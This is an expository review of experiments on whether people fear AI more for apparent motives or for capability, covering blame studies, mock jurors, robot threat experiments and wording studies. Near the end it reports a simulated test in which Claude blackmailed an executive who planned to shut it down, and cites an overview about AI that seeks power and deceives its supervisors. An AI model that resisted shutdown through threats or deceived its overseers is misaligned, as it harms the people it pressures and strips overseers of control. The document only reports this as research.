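This partly supports Gilbert, because the same damage did seem worse when humans were involved. But oil companies do not usually spill oil on purpose, so human responsibility was enough to have this effect, even without malice. Human activity is also largely responsible for global warming, so this finding suggests that people would worry about it more than about natural warming of the same size, and does not explain why they would be indifferent to it.

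Siegrist and Sütterlin also gave people identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and people evaluated nuclear power more negatively, although neither technology has intentions. The researchers explained both results by the affect heuristic, the tendency to judge a risk by the feelings it evokes. On this account, having someone to blame is only one of several things that can evoke bad feelings, and the words "nuclear power" can do so too. The words "artificial intelligence" might have the same effect on people who have seen many films about it.

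The psychologist Paul Slovic had been studying such reactions since the 1970s. His 1987 review *Perception of Risk* described how people rate hazards as riskier when they inspire dread, which goes together with a lack of control, a potential for catastrophe and fatal consequences. Nuclear power scored very high on dread. This is probably the best evidence from outside AI research that people can fear a powerful thing with no motive, and it contradicts a strict reading of version C, that capability alarms people only when a motive seems present. But capability can come with other properties. A large reactor is more powerful than a bicycle, but people also have less control over it, and their fear may come from that.

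People seem to dread harm more when it is deliberate. In *The Diffusion of Fear* (2007), William Burns and Slovic compared reactions to fictional incidents and found that people responded more strongly to terrorism than to an accident. The means of attack mattered too, since anthrax alarmed people more than a bomb did, although both attacks were deliberate.

People may react more strongly to terrorism than to accidents partly because they expect further attacks. When terrorists blow up a gas tank, people learn that someone wants to do this and may try again, whereas they learn little about the tanks in other towns from an accidental explosion. If so, a stronger reaction to the attack does not have to mean that people misjudge the damage.

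### When a machine does the harm

People may not treat a machine's intentions as they treat a person's. The broadest comparison is *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues. They wrote dozens of scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether a human or a machine acted. Each participant judged only one version of a scenario, so nobody could see that the researchers were comparing the two.

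In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching a town. Whoever is in charge can either be sure of saving half of the people or try to save everyone, with a 50% chance of failing. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants judged a machine more harshly than a politician who had made the same choice. They seem to have given the politician much more credit than the machine for trying to save everyone.

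People usually judged machines more harshly than humans in scenarios involving physical harm, and often judged humans more harshly in those involving unfair treatment, such as discrimination in hiring. Hidalgo and colleagues concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

If so, Ames and Fiske's findings will not transfer straightforwardly to AI. People would care most about motive when a human caused the harm, while a self-driving car would alarm them mainly because of what it did. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that people fear AI's intentions and overlook its capabilities.

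However, the result may have another explanation. If nearly everyone thinks that an ordinary machine has no intentions, their ratings of its intentions will hardly vary, so those ratings cannot explain much about how harshly they judge it. They might still react strongly to the rare machine that did seem to mean harm. To find out, researchers would have to describe a machine's harm as deliberate in one version and accidental in another, as Ames and Fiske did with the company head.

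Other studies comparing humans and machines differ on which gets more blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises several. In one, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally and attributed similar mental states to them. In another, by Edmond Awad and colleagues, a human and an automated system shared the driving, and people blamed the automated system less when both made mistakes. A different team found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation it tested. The answer evidently depends on the situation, so a single result is weak evidence about how people blame machines in general.

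### Mock jurors and generative AI

For their own experiment on generative AI, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in civil cases. Each juror judged two of four scenarios: a fake kidnapping that relied on a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The researchers classed all four as unintentional wrongs.

After some training in the legal meaning of fault, the jurors divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three. In a final round, the jurors learned some of the legal rules that turn fault into compensation and could see what each division would cost. These rules rarely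 changed their decisions much.

Most jurors never blamed the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks in both of their scenarios, 69 (36 per cent) gave it some fault in at least one. Jurors gave it some fault in 40 per cent of judgements about the leaked manuscript and 37 per cent of those about the data loss, but only 16 per cent of those about the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those about the weight-loss plan. The researchers wrote the manuscript and data-loss scenarios so that the deploying company helped cause the harm, so jurors were more inclined to blame the AI when its deployer was also at fault.

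The jurors' explanations are more about carelessness than malice. One gave the AI 65 per cent of the fault for the data loss because "it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". Another gave it 35 per cent, but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this. Both blamed the AI as something able to act, but neither suggested that it wanted to do damage.

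When the jurors could no longer blame the AI, its share often went to someone other than the company. Three jurors happened to start with the same division for the leaked manuscript, and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
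| Juror who scaled up everyone's share | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who shifted fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73 per cent), the victim, the user or both received a larger share of the blame. Some of this increase was unavoidable, because the remaining shares have to add up to 100. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also counted the cases in which the victim's or user's share rose by more than proportional scaling would produce, and found 26 out of 95 (27 per cent). In those cases, a belief that the AI was partly responsible may have reduced the company's liability.

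At the end, the jurors rated how much agency and experience they saw in the AI systems they used every day. If blame for AI came from seeing a mind in it, jurors who saw more agency should have given it more fault. The correlation with fault was 0.12 for agency (95 per cent confidence interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 for experience (−0.04 to 0.26). The data are therefore compatible with a weak relation or none, but not with a strong one.

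This test has some weaknesses. The jurors rated the chatbots they knew, and someone may see little planning in her own chatbot but a good deal in a program that deletes a company's files. The agency ratings were also rather noisy, with a reliability of 0.60, where 1 would mean no measurement error, though correcting for this raises the correlation only to about 0.15 (0.12 / √0.60). Most importantly, the study did not vary what the AI seemed to intend. It suggests that people who generally see more mind in AI do not blame it much more, but it does not show how they would react to an AI that appeared to delete the files out of spite.

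The experiment also shows how capability can matter to blame when there is no motive. Nguyen and colleagues used a model of blame developed by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, in which people who think someone caused a harm unintentionally then consider whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. Among parties who had caused harm unintentionally, those who met more of these two conditions received at least as large a share of the fault as the others in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random.

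The researchers tested this only on the victim, the user and the company. If people apply the same reasoning to AI, they will blame a self-driving car more for hitting a cyclist when they believe it could have seen her and stopped. As the cars improve, each remaining accident will look less excusable, even to people who are sure the car meant no harm.

### The difference between blame and fear

People can feel blame and fear separately, because blame is about something that has happened and fear is about something that might. A cyclist may not blame a self-driving car for an accident with an obvious mechanical cause, such as a faulty camera, but still fear every other car with the same camera. She may also blame a driver who ran her down on purpose but not fear him, because he is in prison.

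How much people should fear a harm depends on how likely it is as well as how bad it would be. Ames and Fiske's participants estimated only how bad it had been. Suppose that a drought like the one in the river experiment comes once every 20 years, and that the man who diverted the river has an even chance of doing it again next year. The expected loss next year is then $143 from drought (2,862 × 0.05) and $1,431 from the man (2,862 × 0.5). Someone who estimated the past damage perfectly would still have ten times as much to fear from the man as from drought. If the man has died and the drought is getting worse, they would have more to fear from drought. In either case, we cannot infer from the overestimate of $5,120 how much people would fear the next shortage.

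Judgements of character may link the two. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that people judge someone's character largely by that person's intentions and desires, because they want to predict what the person will do in other situations. These judgements can differ from judgements of the act. In earlier research they describe, people thought badly of someone who wanted to kill one person to save others, even when they agreed that the killing was right. In another study, people thought worse of a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with his own likeness than of one who asked for a cash bonus, although they did not think either request was wrong.

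An AI might provoke the same kind of reaction before it has harmed anyone. People could decide that a car that takes a passenger the wrong way out of curiosity has done nothing terrible, and still not want to ride in it again. A study of blame would miss this reluctance, because the car has caused no harm. The mock jurors' lack of interest in AI minds is therefore weak evidence that perceived agency has no effect on fear.

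Shares of fault also have to add up to 100 per cent, so a juror who assigns more to the user must assign less to the company, the victim or the AI. Fear has no fixed total, and someone who becomes more afraid of criminals who use AI to clone voices may well become more afraid of the AI too.

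## Experiments that change what an AI is said to be or do

To find out what makes an AI frightening, researchers can randomly assign people to read a page or watch a short film that describes one in different ways, then ask how dangerous AI seems. If the groups answer differently, the description is the likely cause. It is harder to tell which part of the description mattered, because people who learn that a machine has its own goals may also change their minds about what it can do. The experiments in this section all change the supposed facts about the machine. Experiments that change only the wording are a separate kind of evidence.

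### The Corion experiments

Pauketat and colleagues ran the most thorough of these studies. Their four experiments with Corion, the fictional assistant, included 2,702 US adults. Experiment 1 varied whether Corion was autonomous, Experiment 2 varied whether it was sentient, and Experiments 3 and 4 varied both.

Before the main experiments, the researchers ran three pilot studies, partly to learn what ordinary people mean by "autonomy" and "sentience". For autonomy, participants gave high rankings to capacities such as free will, self-control, independence from others and changing one's goals. For sentience, they favoured feelings, including pain, pleasure and moods, but free will came up again, so people's ideas of the two already overlapped.

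Each description had seven statements and a version of the cool breeze story. The autonomous Corion "acts completely independently from others in the world", while the non-autonomous one was off when the breeze came and stayed off until somebody needed a calculation. The sentient Corion felt "intense pleasure" and enjoyed the cool air for the rest of the day, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

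The autonomy text is fairly close to a test of apparent motive, because Pauketat and colleagues wrote it to convey inner goals and motivations as well as independence. But the only motive it describes is curiosity about the weather, which is harmless. The autonomous Corion can also turn itself on at any time, an ability the other Corion lacks.

Every participant then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon Corion was blamed for a mistake and had to work overtime while its colleagues stopped. This shared story cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups, but it may have affected the size of the difference, since an independent machine with a grievance is more worrying than one without.

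The questions about danger and policy were about AI in general. Participants rated statements such as "Robots/AIs may be harmful to future generations of people" and said whether they would support bans on advanced AI, including a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans". The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, converted from other statistics for Experiments 3 and 4. "n.s." means not statistically significant, and a dash means the experiment did not test the effect.

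| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived harm | Autonomy on support for bans | Sentience on perceived harm | Sentience on support for bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.28 | n.s. | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24 | n.s. | n.s. | −0.15 |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

These effects are easier to picture as a comparison between two people. Pick one reader of the autonomy text and one reader of the non-autonomy text at random. If both groups' ratings follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that the first reader rates AI as more harmful is

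chance = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. With no effect the chance is 50 per cent. For d = 0.28, it is Φ(0.198), or about 58 per cent.

For two groups of equal size, a share of variance s, such as the 0.3 per cent in Experiment 4, converts to d as follows:

d = 2 × √(s / (1 − s)) = 2 × √(0.003 / 0.997) = 0.11

That means that in about 53 of 100 such pairs, the reader of the autonomy text would see more harm than the other reader.

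The effect of autonomy seems to shrink from one experiment to the next, but the samples are too small to be sure. Experiment 1 probably overestimated it, because with 254 people an effect must reach about d = 0.25 to be significant, and a small effect reaches that only when chance exaggerates it. Averaging the three estimates, with more weight for the larger samples, gives d = 0.17, or a chance of about 55 per cent. This supports version A, that apparent motive raises alarm, but the effect is small. The experiments do not test versions B and C, because they never varied how capable Corion was at its job.

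Experiment 4 was also large enough to make it unlikely that autonomy raises support for bans by much more than d = 0.1. The choice of questions may partly explain the lack of a larger effect, since people learn nothing about AI-enhanced humans from an assistant that switches itself on.

The results for sentience differ between experiments and are harder to explain. Pauketat and colleagues considered two reasons for the change between Experiments 2 and 3. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, and the news about AI had changed. Experiment 3 also labelled autonomy and sentience as separate, which may have clashed with what people already believed. The researchers removed the labels for Experiment 4, but sentience still had no effect on perceived harm, so the labels were probably not the cause.

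They also suggested that a machine that can feel alarms people mainly when they assume it is also autonomous. Participants in Experiment 2 could have assumed this, because they weren't told whether Corion was autonomous, and an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4 fits the idea. If it is right, the alarm in Experiment 2 was really about autonomy. But the effects on support for bans went up, then down, then vanished, so they could also be mostly chance.

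### Robots that look human and outperform people

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) describes an older experiment that did vary ability. The researchers showed 311 people in the United States a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 was an android with skin, hair and clothes, built as a copy of its engineer. NAO was a humanoid robot with a head and limbs, but nobody would mistake it for a person.

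Both robots spoke the same words in the same recorded voice. In half of the films, the robot and a narrator claimed that the new generation of robots could outperform humans at weight-lifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. In the other half, they claimed only that the robots could do these things. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much robots in general threatened people's jobs, safety and resources (realistic threat) and human uniqueness (identity threat). They also rated their support for robotics research from 1 to 10.

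| | No comparison with people | Outperforms people |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic threat: humanoid | 4.49 | 4.25 |
| Realistic threat: android | 4.33 | 4.88 |
| Identity threat: humanoid | 3.74 | 3.65 |
| Identity threat: android | 3.87 | 4.56 |
| Support for research: humanoid | 5.21 | 5.85 |
| Support for research: android | 5.94 | 5.12 |

Participants found the android more threatening than the humanoid only when they heard that robots could outperform people. In that case the gap in realistic threat was 0.63 points (d = 0.50), so a random viewer of the android film would see more threat than a random viewer of the humanoid film about 64 per cent of the time. Superior ability on its own made no significant difference. Viewers of the humanoid film gave slightly lower threat ratings when they heard that robots could outperform people.

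This looks very much like version C, with three similar cells and one that stands out, but human-likeness is different from motive. Neither robot expressed a wish, and the researchers did not ask whether the android seemed to want anything. People might fear an android that outperforms them because it could take jobs that need someone who looks human, or because they could not tell it apart from a person in a conflict. Yogeeswaran and colleagues thought viewers might assume the humanoid was under human control, which would bring the result closer to a finding about motive, but they did not measure this.

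The difference in ability was also smaller than it sounds. In a pilot study, 85 people watched the interview and rated the robots' ability to do physical and mental tasks. Both robots averaged between 5.6 and 6.1 out of 7. If participants in the main study who heard no comparison were equally impressed, the claim that robots outperform humans could not have made the robots seem much more capable. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that capability does not matter by itself.

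People's policy views moved in line with how threatened they felt, unlike in the Corion experiments. The film that caused the most alarm also produced the lowest support for research. The policy question was closer to what people had just watched, and declining to spend taxpayers' money on robots is a milder step than banning a technology worldwide.

### Machines that disobey or serve someone else

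The same research group then tested the effect of autonomy in *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017). The researchers showed people in the United States a film of robots performing various tasks. They told some participants that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Participants who were told the robots were autonomous perceived more realistic and identity threat, had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

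A robot that might refuse an order suggests a will of its own more strongly than an assistant that likes reading about the weather, so in that respect this is better evidence for version A than the Corion experiments. It is worse evidence in another respect, because the ability to disregard commands is a power as well as a sign of motive, and a robot that nobody can stop is dangerous even if it is just broken. Slovic's work links dread to a lack of control, so it would predict the same result without any motive.

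*Robocalypse?* describes an experiment in which 163 German university students read about a robot called VIVA, which was presented as having either high or low autonomy. Those who read about high autonomy felt more torn about VIVA, although they did not report a larger number of conflicting thoughts and feelings. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant in an analysis with further controls.

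Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying a hostile motive in *Suspicious of AI?*. They studied conspiracy beliefs about AI, such as the belief that governments or corporations collect personal information through an app so that they can control society. In three experiments, they independently varied an AI's autonomy and whose interests it served. One AI, ShopWise, recommended products in a shopping app. It either needed instructions from users or did not, and aimed to maximise either the users' interests or the developers'. Another, ChatBanker, was a banking assistant that served either its users or the bank.

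Both changes increased conspiracy beliefs every time. In the first experiment, the average for ShopWise rose from 2.83 to 3.74 out of 7 when the app was autonomous, and from 2.97 to 3.61 when it served the developers. The researchers also asked how much such technology made people worry that something bad would happen to society, which is closer to the alarm at issue here. The effects below are again given as Cohen's d, calculated from the group averages.

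| Experiment | Participants | Autonomy on perceived threat | Serving the company on perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShopWise, United States | 400 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| ChatBanker, United States | 400 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| ShopWise, United States and China | 797 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

Each figure for the samples of 400 could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. The ranking also depends on how strong each description was. Autonomy's smaller effect is unsurprising, because the ChatBanker text raised autonomy ratings by only half a point, from 3.04 to 3.56, while the statement about whose interests ChatBanker served changed ratings of shared interests by almost three points.

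Zhao and colleagues argued that an autonomous AI is threatening partly because it is more capable. If so, their experiments roughly test the idea from the warmth and competence theory that ability makes an enemy more dangerous. That idea predicts that an AI that was both autonomous and working against its users would raise suspicion by more than the sum of the two separate effects. This interaction was not significant for conspiracy beliefs in any of the three experiments, although its pattern differed between the United States and China in the last one. With about 100 to 200 people in each cell, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

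It is also unclear whose motive alarmed people. A customer who learns that ChatBanker serves the bank may be alarmed by the bank's motive without believing that the software has one of its own. In an earlier survey by Zhao and colleagues, half of the statements were about humans using AI for a plot and half were about AI itself plotting. Answers to the two halves were so closely correlated (0.78) that the researchers combined them. Part of what looks like fear of an AI's intentions may be fear of its owners.

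That survey also offers some support for version B. Its 300 participants rated AI in general on several qualities. Perceived threat to society correlated with perceived autonomy (0.28) and shared interests (−0.28), but hardly at all with perceived intelligence (0.05).

This relationship may be weak because two tendencies largely cancel out. Participants who rated AI as more intelligent also tended to see it as more autonomous (0.42), which was associated with more perceived threat, but they also tended to think its interests matched those of humans (0.35), which was associated with less. Since the survey did not change what anyone believed, it cannot show whether seeing AI as autonomous made people afraid or the reverse.

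### When an AI only becomes cleverer

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to vary how intelligent an AI seems and see what else people then believe about it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports three pilot studies in the United Kingdom that did this. In the first, 331 people read supposed expert views on the future of AI. One group read that AI was likely to become far more intelligent than the cleverest human, and the other read that it could never become smart in the way humans are.

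In the second experiment, 374 people read about OmegaAI, a fictional system for developing vaccines. In one version, independent experts found that it could identify a promising vaccine in minutes, a task that had taken scientists years. In the other, its answers made almost no sense and mentioned proteins that do not exist. Participants rated AI in general or OmegaAI from 1 to 7.

| | Future AI: limited | Future AI: superhuman | OmegaAI: unimpressive | OmegaAI: brilliant |
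|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.21 | 6.13 | 3.60 | 5.42 |
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

In both studies, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral (d = 0.48 for future AI and 0.63 for OmegaAI), although neither text mentioned its values. They judged its morality by how far it would support the ethical values that humans agree are important. In the third study, 362 people rated an ordinary OmegaAI and then read that a breakthrough had made it either much more intelligent or much more moral. Those who read that it had become more intelligent raised their ratings of its morality.

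Many AI researchers think this inference is a mistake. They hold that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting this thesis. The result means that describing an AI's capability also changes what people assume about its motives, in this case for the better.

Reading about superhuman AI raised perceived danger by d = 0.70, so a random reader of that text would see more danger than a random reader of the other text about 69 per cent of the time. The text does not attribute any aim to AI, yet its effect is well over twice that of autonomy in Experiment 1 with Corion, which is the reverse of what Version B would predict.

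The two effects are not directly comparable, however. Myers and Everett described the future of AI in general and then asked about AI in general, while participants in the Corion experiments had to generalise from one odd assistant. Some readers of the superhuman text may have remembered films and imagined a motive for the AI. Readers of that text did not expect AI to have worse morals, but the researchers did not ask whether they expected it to pursue goals of its own.

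People may also have compared AI's intelligence with its morality. On average, readers of the superhuman text thought AI would be more intelligent than a human (1.78 on a scale from −3 to 3) but less moral (−1.16). They expected better morals than the other group did, but the warmth and competence theory would still predict alarm at something more able and less moral than a person, even without malice.

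OmegaAI gained about as much in perceived intelligence as AI in general did, but people rated the brilliant version slightly less dangerous than the unimpressive one (d = 0.22), although the evidence for a real difference was inconclusive. OmegaAI's ability served an obviously good purpose, whereas the superhuman AI of the future had no particular purpose. The unimpressive OmegaAI was also alarming, because its errors could lead to a vaccine made from proteins that do not exist. Greater capability can therefore make an AI seem less dangerous as well as more, depending on what people think the capability is for and what happens when it is missing.

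Other experiments found that capability can make people uncomfortable without any sign of a motive. In *Head and Heart*, Grundke (2023) reports that people found robots that could read thoughts eerier than robots that could read emotions. The eerier robots had the less human ability, since people can often tell what someone else feels but cannot read minds. In two further experiments, one with 104 people in a laboratory and one with 589 online, people felt their status was threatened when they worked with a machine that did job-related tasks better than humans.

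But those who felt more threatened were more willing to interact with the machine. Grundke found that its usefulness explained both reactions, since a machine that does someone's job well is both threatening and worth having. This is another case in which perceived threat did not predict what people want done about a technology.

### Agency that people like and trust

In two of Grundke's experiments, describing a robot as able to think for itself did not make people like it less, which suggests that apparent motive does not always raise alarm. Both experiments used films of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics. In the first, 559 people read either that Atlas was a simple tool or that it could think and feel, and both groups liked it equally well. In the second, 396 people heard a narrator describe it either as a tool that needed a program for every task or as a co-worker that could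 act independently of human commands and had some emotions. Those who heard the co-worker description liked Atlas slightly more, by 3.61 to 3.38 out of 5.

That difference is about d = 0.27, almost the same size as the effect of autonomy on perceived harm in Experiment 1 with Corion, but in favour of the machine. Someone can like a robot and still expect robots to harm future generations. Grundke also points out that participants only saw Atlas moving about and doing physical tasks, so they may have found it hard to believe that it had a mind.

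Failure seemed to make viewers like Atlas less. Some of the films showed a man with a hockey stick pushing a box out of the robot's reach and then knocking the robot over. Viewers felt sorry for it, and those who felt more sympathy liked it more. But once the analysis controlled for sympathy, viewers who had seen the attack liked the robot less than those who had not. Grundke concluded that its apparent incompetence put people off.

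This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments did not vary competence. The films differed in many ways, and an 89-kilogram robot that falls over when pushed could hurt someone. Still, the explanation would fit the reaction to the useless version of OmegaAI. People may be wary of incompetent machines as well as overly capable ones.

Perceived agency can also make people more willing to rely on a machine. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had people play a trust game with bots. The player receives some money and decides how much to send to the bot. That amount triples, and the bot decides how much to return. Sending everything makes sense only if the player expects the bot to share.

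In an experiment with 150 people, players read one sentence stating whether a bot was capable of "planning actions and exercising self-control" and another stating whether it could feel pain. They sent more money to bots described as able to plan, whether or not those bots were also described as able to feel pain. In a different game, where the bot made no decisions and the player chose how much to give away, players gave more to bots described as able to feel pain. Oudah and colleagues argue that people care about agency in something that might help or harm them, and about feeling in something they might help or harm.

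The result seems to contradict the findings on autonomy, but the situations were different. A bot that can plan is better able to keep its side of a bargain, and nothing suggested that this one planned to keep the money. Corion showed its independence partly by abandoning its work. The players also risked only a small sum, and someone might reasonably trust a bot with a few dollars but still worry about what similar machines could do with more.

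Trust and perceived danger can rise together, as they did when Myers and Everett's participants read about superhuman AI. Researchers could therefore conclude from the same participants that people welcome more capable machines or that people fear them, depending on whether they measured only trust or only perceived danger.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies crosses motive with capability. Yogeeswaran and colleagues came close, but they varied appearance instead of motive. Zhao and colleagues varied something like motive, but crossed it with autonomy, which is at most partly a matter of capability. An experiment that crossed motive with capability would have four groups, like the hypothetical one with the self-driving car. The existing studies suggest how to write the descriptions.

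The text for high capability without motive should state what the car is for and that it pursues nothing else. Otherwise readers will imagine values for it, as they did for OmegaAI. The text for motive without high capability should not give the car new powers. For example, the car could prefer the coast road but always obey its passenger. If it could ignore its passenger, it would also have an ability that the other cars lack. The experiment should include several kinds of machine, in case the result depends on something specific to cars. Participants should answer separate questions about the machine described and about AI in general, and the experiment should measure worry, perceived threat and policy support separately.

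Version B has a simple test in this design. Let N be the average alarm of people who read about a modest car with no motive, M the average for motive alone, K the average for capability alone, and MK the average for both. The average effect of each factor is then

motive: ((M − N) + (MK − K)) / 2

capability: ((K − N) + (MK − M)) / 2

The effect of motive minus the effect of capability is M − K, so Version B depends entirely on whether the weak car with a motive alarms people more than the powerful car without one.

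How many people the experiment needs depends on how small a gap it should be able to detect. A gap of d = 0.2 would be modest, but still larger than the average effect of autonomy on perceived harm in the Corion experiments. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and with 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it exists, the number of people in each group is

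n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 392

The experiment would need about 390 people in each of its four groups, or about 1,570 in total. That is only slightly more than Experiment 4 with Corion, so it would be quite affordable. If the true gap were only 0.11, each group would need about 1,300 people. Any result would apply only to the particular motive and capability described, because motive and capability have no common unit.

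Version C would need a larger sample because it compares two differences, and each of the four averages adds noise. If capability raises alarm by 0.2 standard deviations more when a motive is present than when it is absent, detecting this with the same power would require 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² = 784 people in each group. The total would be about 3,100, roughly twice as many as in the largest Corion experiment.

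## Experiments that change only the wording

People who write about AI often say that a chatbot "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics object that these verbs make people see a mind in software. If they are right, and if apparent motive raises alarm, a writer could make AI seem more dangerous just by choosing different verbs. Researchers can test this by giving people the same facts in different words.

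### Human-like words and motives

Describing a system in human terms is different from giving it a motive, as these sentences about a self-driving car show:

| | No motive of its own | A motive of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical wording | The software processes camera images and outputs a steering angle. | The software selects the coast road, whatever address the passenger enters. |
| Human-like wording | The car sees the road and decides how to steer. | The car loves the sea and goes there, whatever its passenger wants. |

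The two sentences on the right describe a car that behaves differently from the car on the left. The Corion experiments compared the two columns, because the autonomous Corion did things that the other one did not. Experiments on wording compare the rows, mostly within the left-hand column.

### The same articles in two versions

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments. The researchers recruited 900 people in the United States with no background in computer science, and kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly. Each person completed a survey about AI, read seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles, and completed a second survey.

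Four of the five groups read neutral explanations. Two of these groups read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and two about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. In each pair, one group read a human-like version, which used verbs that usually apply to people or made the AI the one that acts. The other read a plain version, which used more mechanical verbs and presented the AI as a tool. For example, one language-model group read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

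In the surveys, participants gave their views on who was responsible when AI caused harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it would replace human workers, how much safety testing could achieve, and whether AI was good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues then compared how much each group's views had changed.

Hou and colleagues reported the results as Bayes factors. A non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find one, and a Bayes factor helps to tell these apart. Each Bayes factor below is how many times more probable the data are if wording makes no difference than if it makes some difference. They counted values above 3 as moderate evidence for no difference, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

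| | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility for harm | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Loss of control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Replacement of workers | 9.2 | 3.3 | 8.8 |
| Safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Overall impact | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore now be about 88 per cent sure (7.1 / 8.1) that wording has no effect on fears of losing control. When Hou and colleagues combined the technologies, the results favoured no difference on 12 of the 13 outcomes they analysed and were inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers.

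These numbers depend on what "some difference" means. Hou and colleagues assumed that if wording matters, it typically shifts opinions by around half a point on a five-point scale. That is a fairly large shift, so data showing a tiny one will count heavily against it. When they assumed shifts half as large, the Bayes factors for loss of control fell to 1.1 for language models and 2.6 for recommendation systems, both inconclusive.

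It is therefore useful to work out how large an effect the data still allow. Readers of the human-like versions ended up only about 0.03 points more worried about losing control than readers of the plain versions. When the observed effect is this close to zero, the Bayes factor is roughly the assumed shift divided by the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance):

standard error ≈ 0.5 / 7.1 = 0.07

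The 95 per cent interval is then 0.03 ± 0.14, or from about −0.1 to 0.2 points. The upper end is about 4 per cent of the scale. In the first Corion experiment, autonomy raised perceived harm by about 8 per cent of that experiment's scale. Human-like wording therefore probably has a smaller effect than autonomy had there, but it could still have some effect.

The human-like versions also contained very little about motive. Hou and colleagues sorted human-like language into seven kinds, only one of which concerns wants and intentions. They mostly described language models as learning, reasoning and understanding. They described recommendation systems as "racing to learn" what people like, which is a goal, but not a sinister one. Some of the edits also made the systems sound more capable, as when "complex sets of algorithms" became "smart engines", so a difference between the groups would not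 have shown whether motive or capability was responsible.

The edits did change a motive in one place. The human-like text on language models mentioned efforts to stop a superintelligence "from going rogue", while the plain text mentioned only research on making advanced models predictable and reliable. Readers of the human-like text were about 0.12 points more worried about losing control, but this result was inconclusive. One phrase in seven pages is also a very weak test of version A.

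### The articles that warned of danger

The fifth group, of 97 people, read excerpts about the dangers of AI. Hou and colleagues included this group to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all, and it did. Ratings of AI's impact on society fell by 0.40 points, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. Views on AI replacing workers hardly changed.

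Surprisingly, the result for loss of control was inconclusive, and agreement fell slightly, with declines in all five groups. This is probably because the two surveys used different statements. The first included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included the claim that humans may be unable to turn off advanced AI.

All five groups started between 3.17 and 3.23, so it is fairer to compare their final scores. People who read the warnings averaged 3.07, compared with about 2.85 for those who read about language models and 2.47 for those who read about recommendation systems. The warnings therefore probably did make people more worried about losing control, although Hou and colleagues do not report a test of this comparison.

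The study was not designed to show which part of the warnings had this effect. The three excerpts cover capability, motive and human misuse:

- An overview from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, compares the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. However, most of the excerpt is about AI systems that pursue goals of their own, seek power and deceive their supervisors.
- A New York Times article reports why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind chatbots, left Google. He worries that AI will become smarter than people, take their jobs and help "bad actors". There is almost nothing about what an AI might want.
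- An article by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a simulated test. Claude read a company's emails, found out that an executive planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal his affair.

More of the text is about motive than about capability, but the two are often impossible to separate. The blackmail is alarming both because Claude seems to want to stay on and because it can work out from a pile of emails how to put pressure on someone. Comparing this group with the others is like comparing a powerful, scheming machine with a modest tool, so the result fits versions A, B and C equally well.

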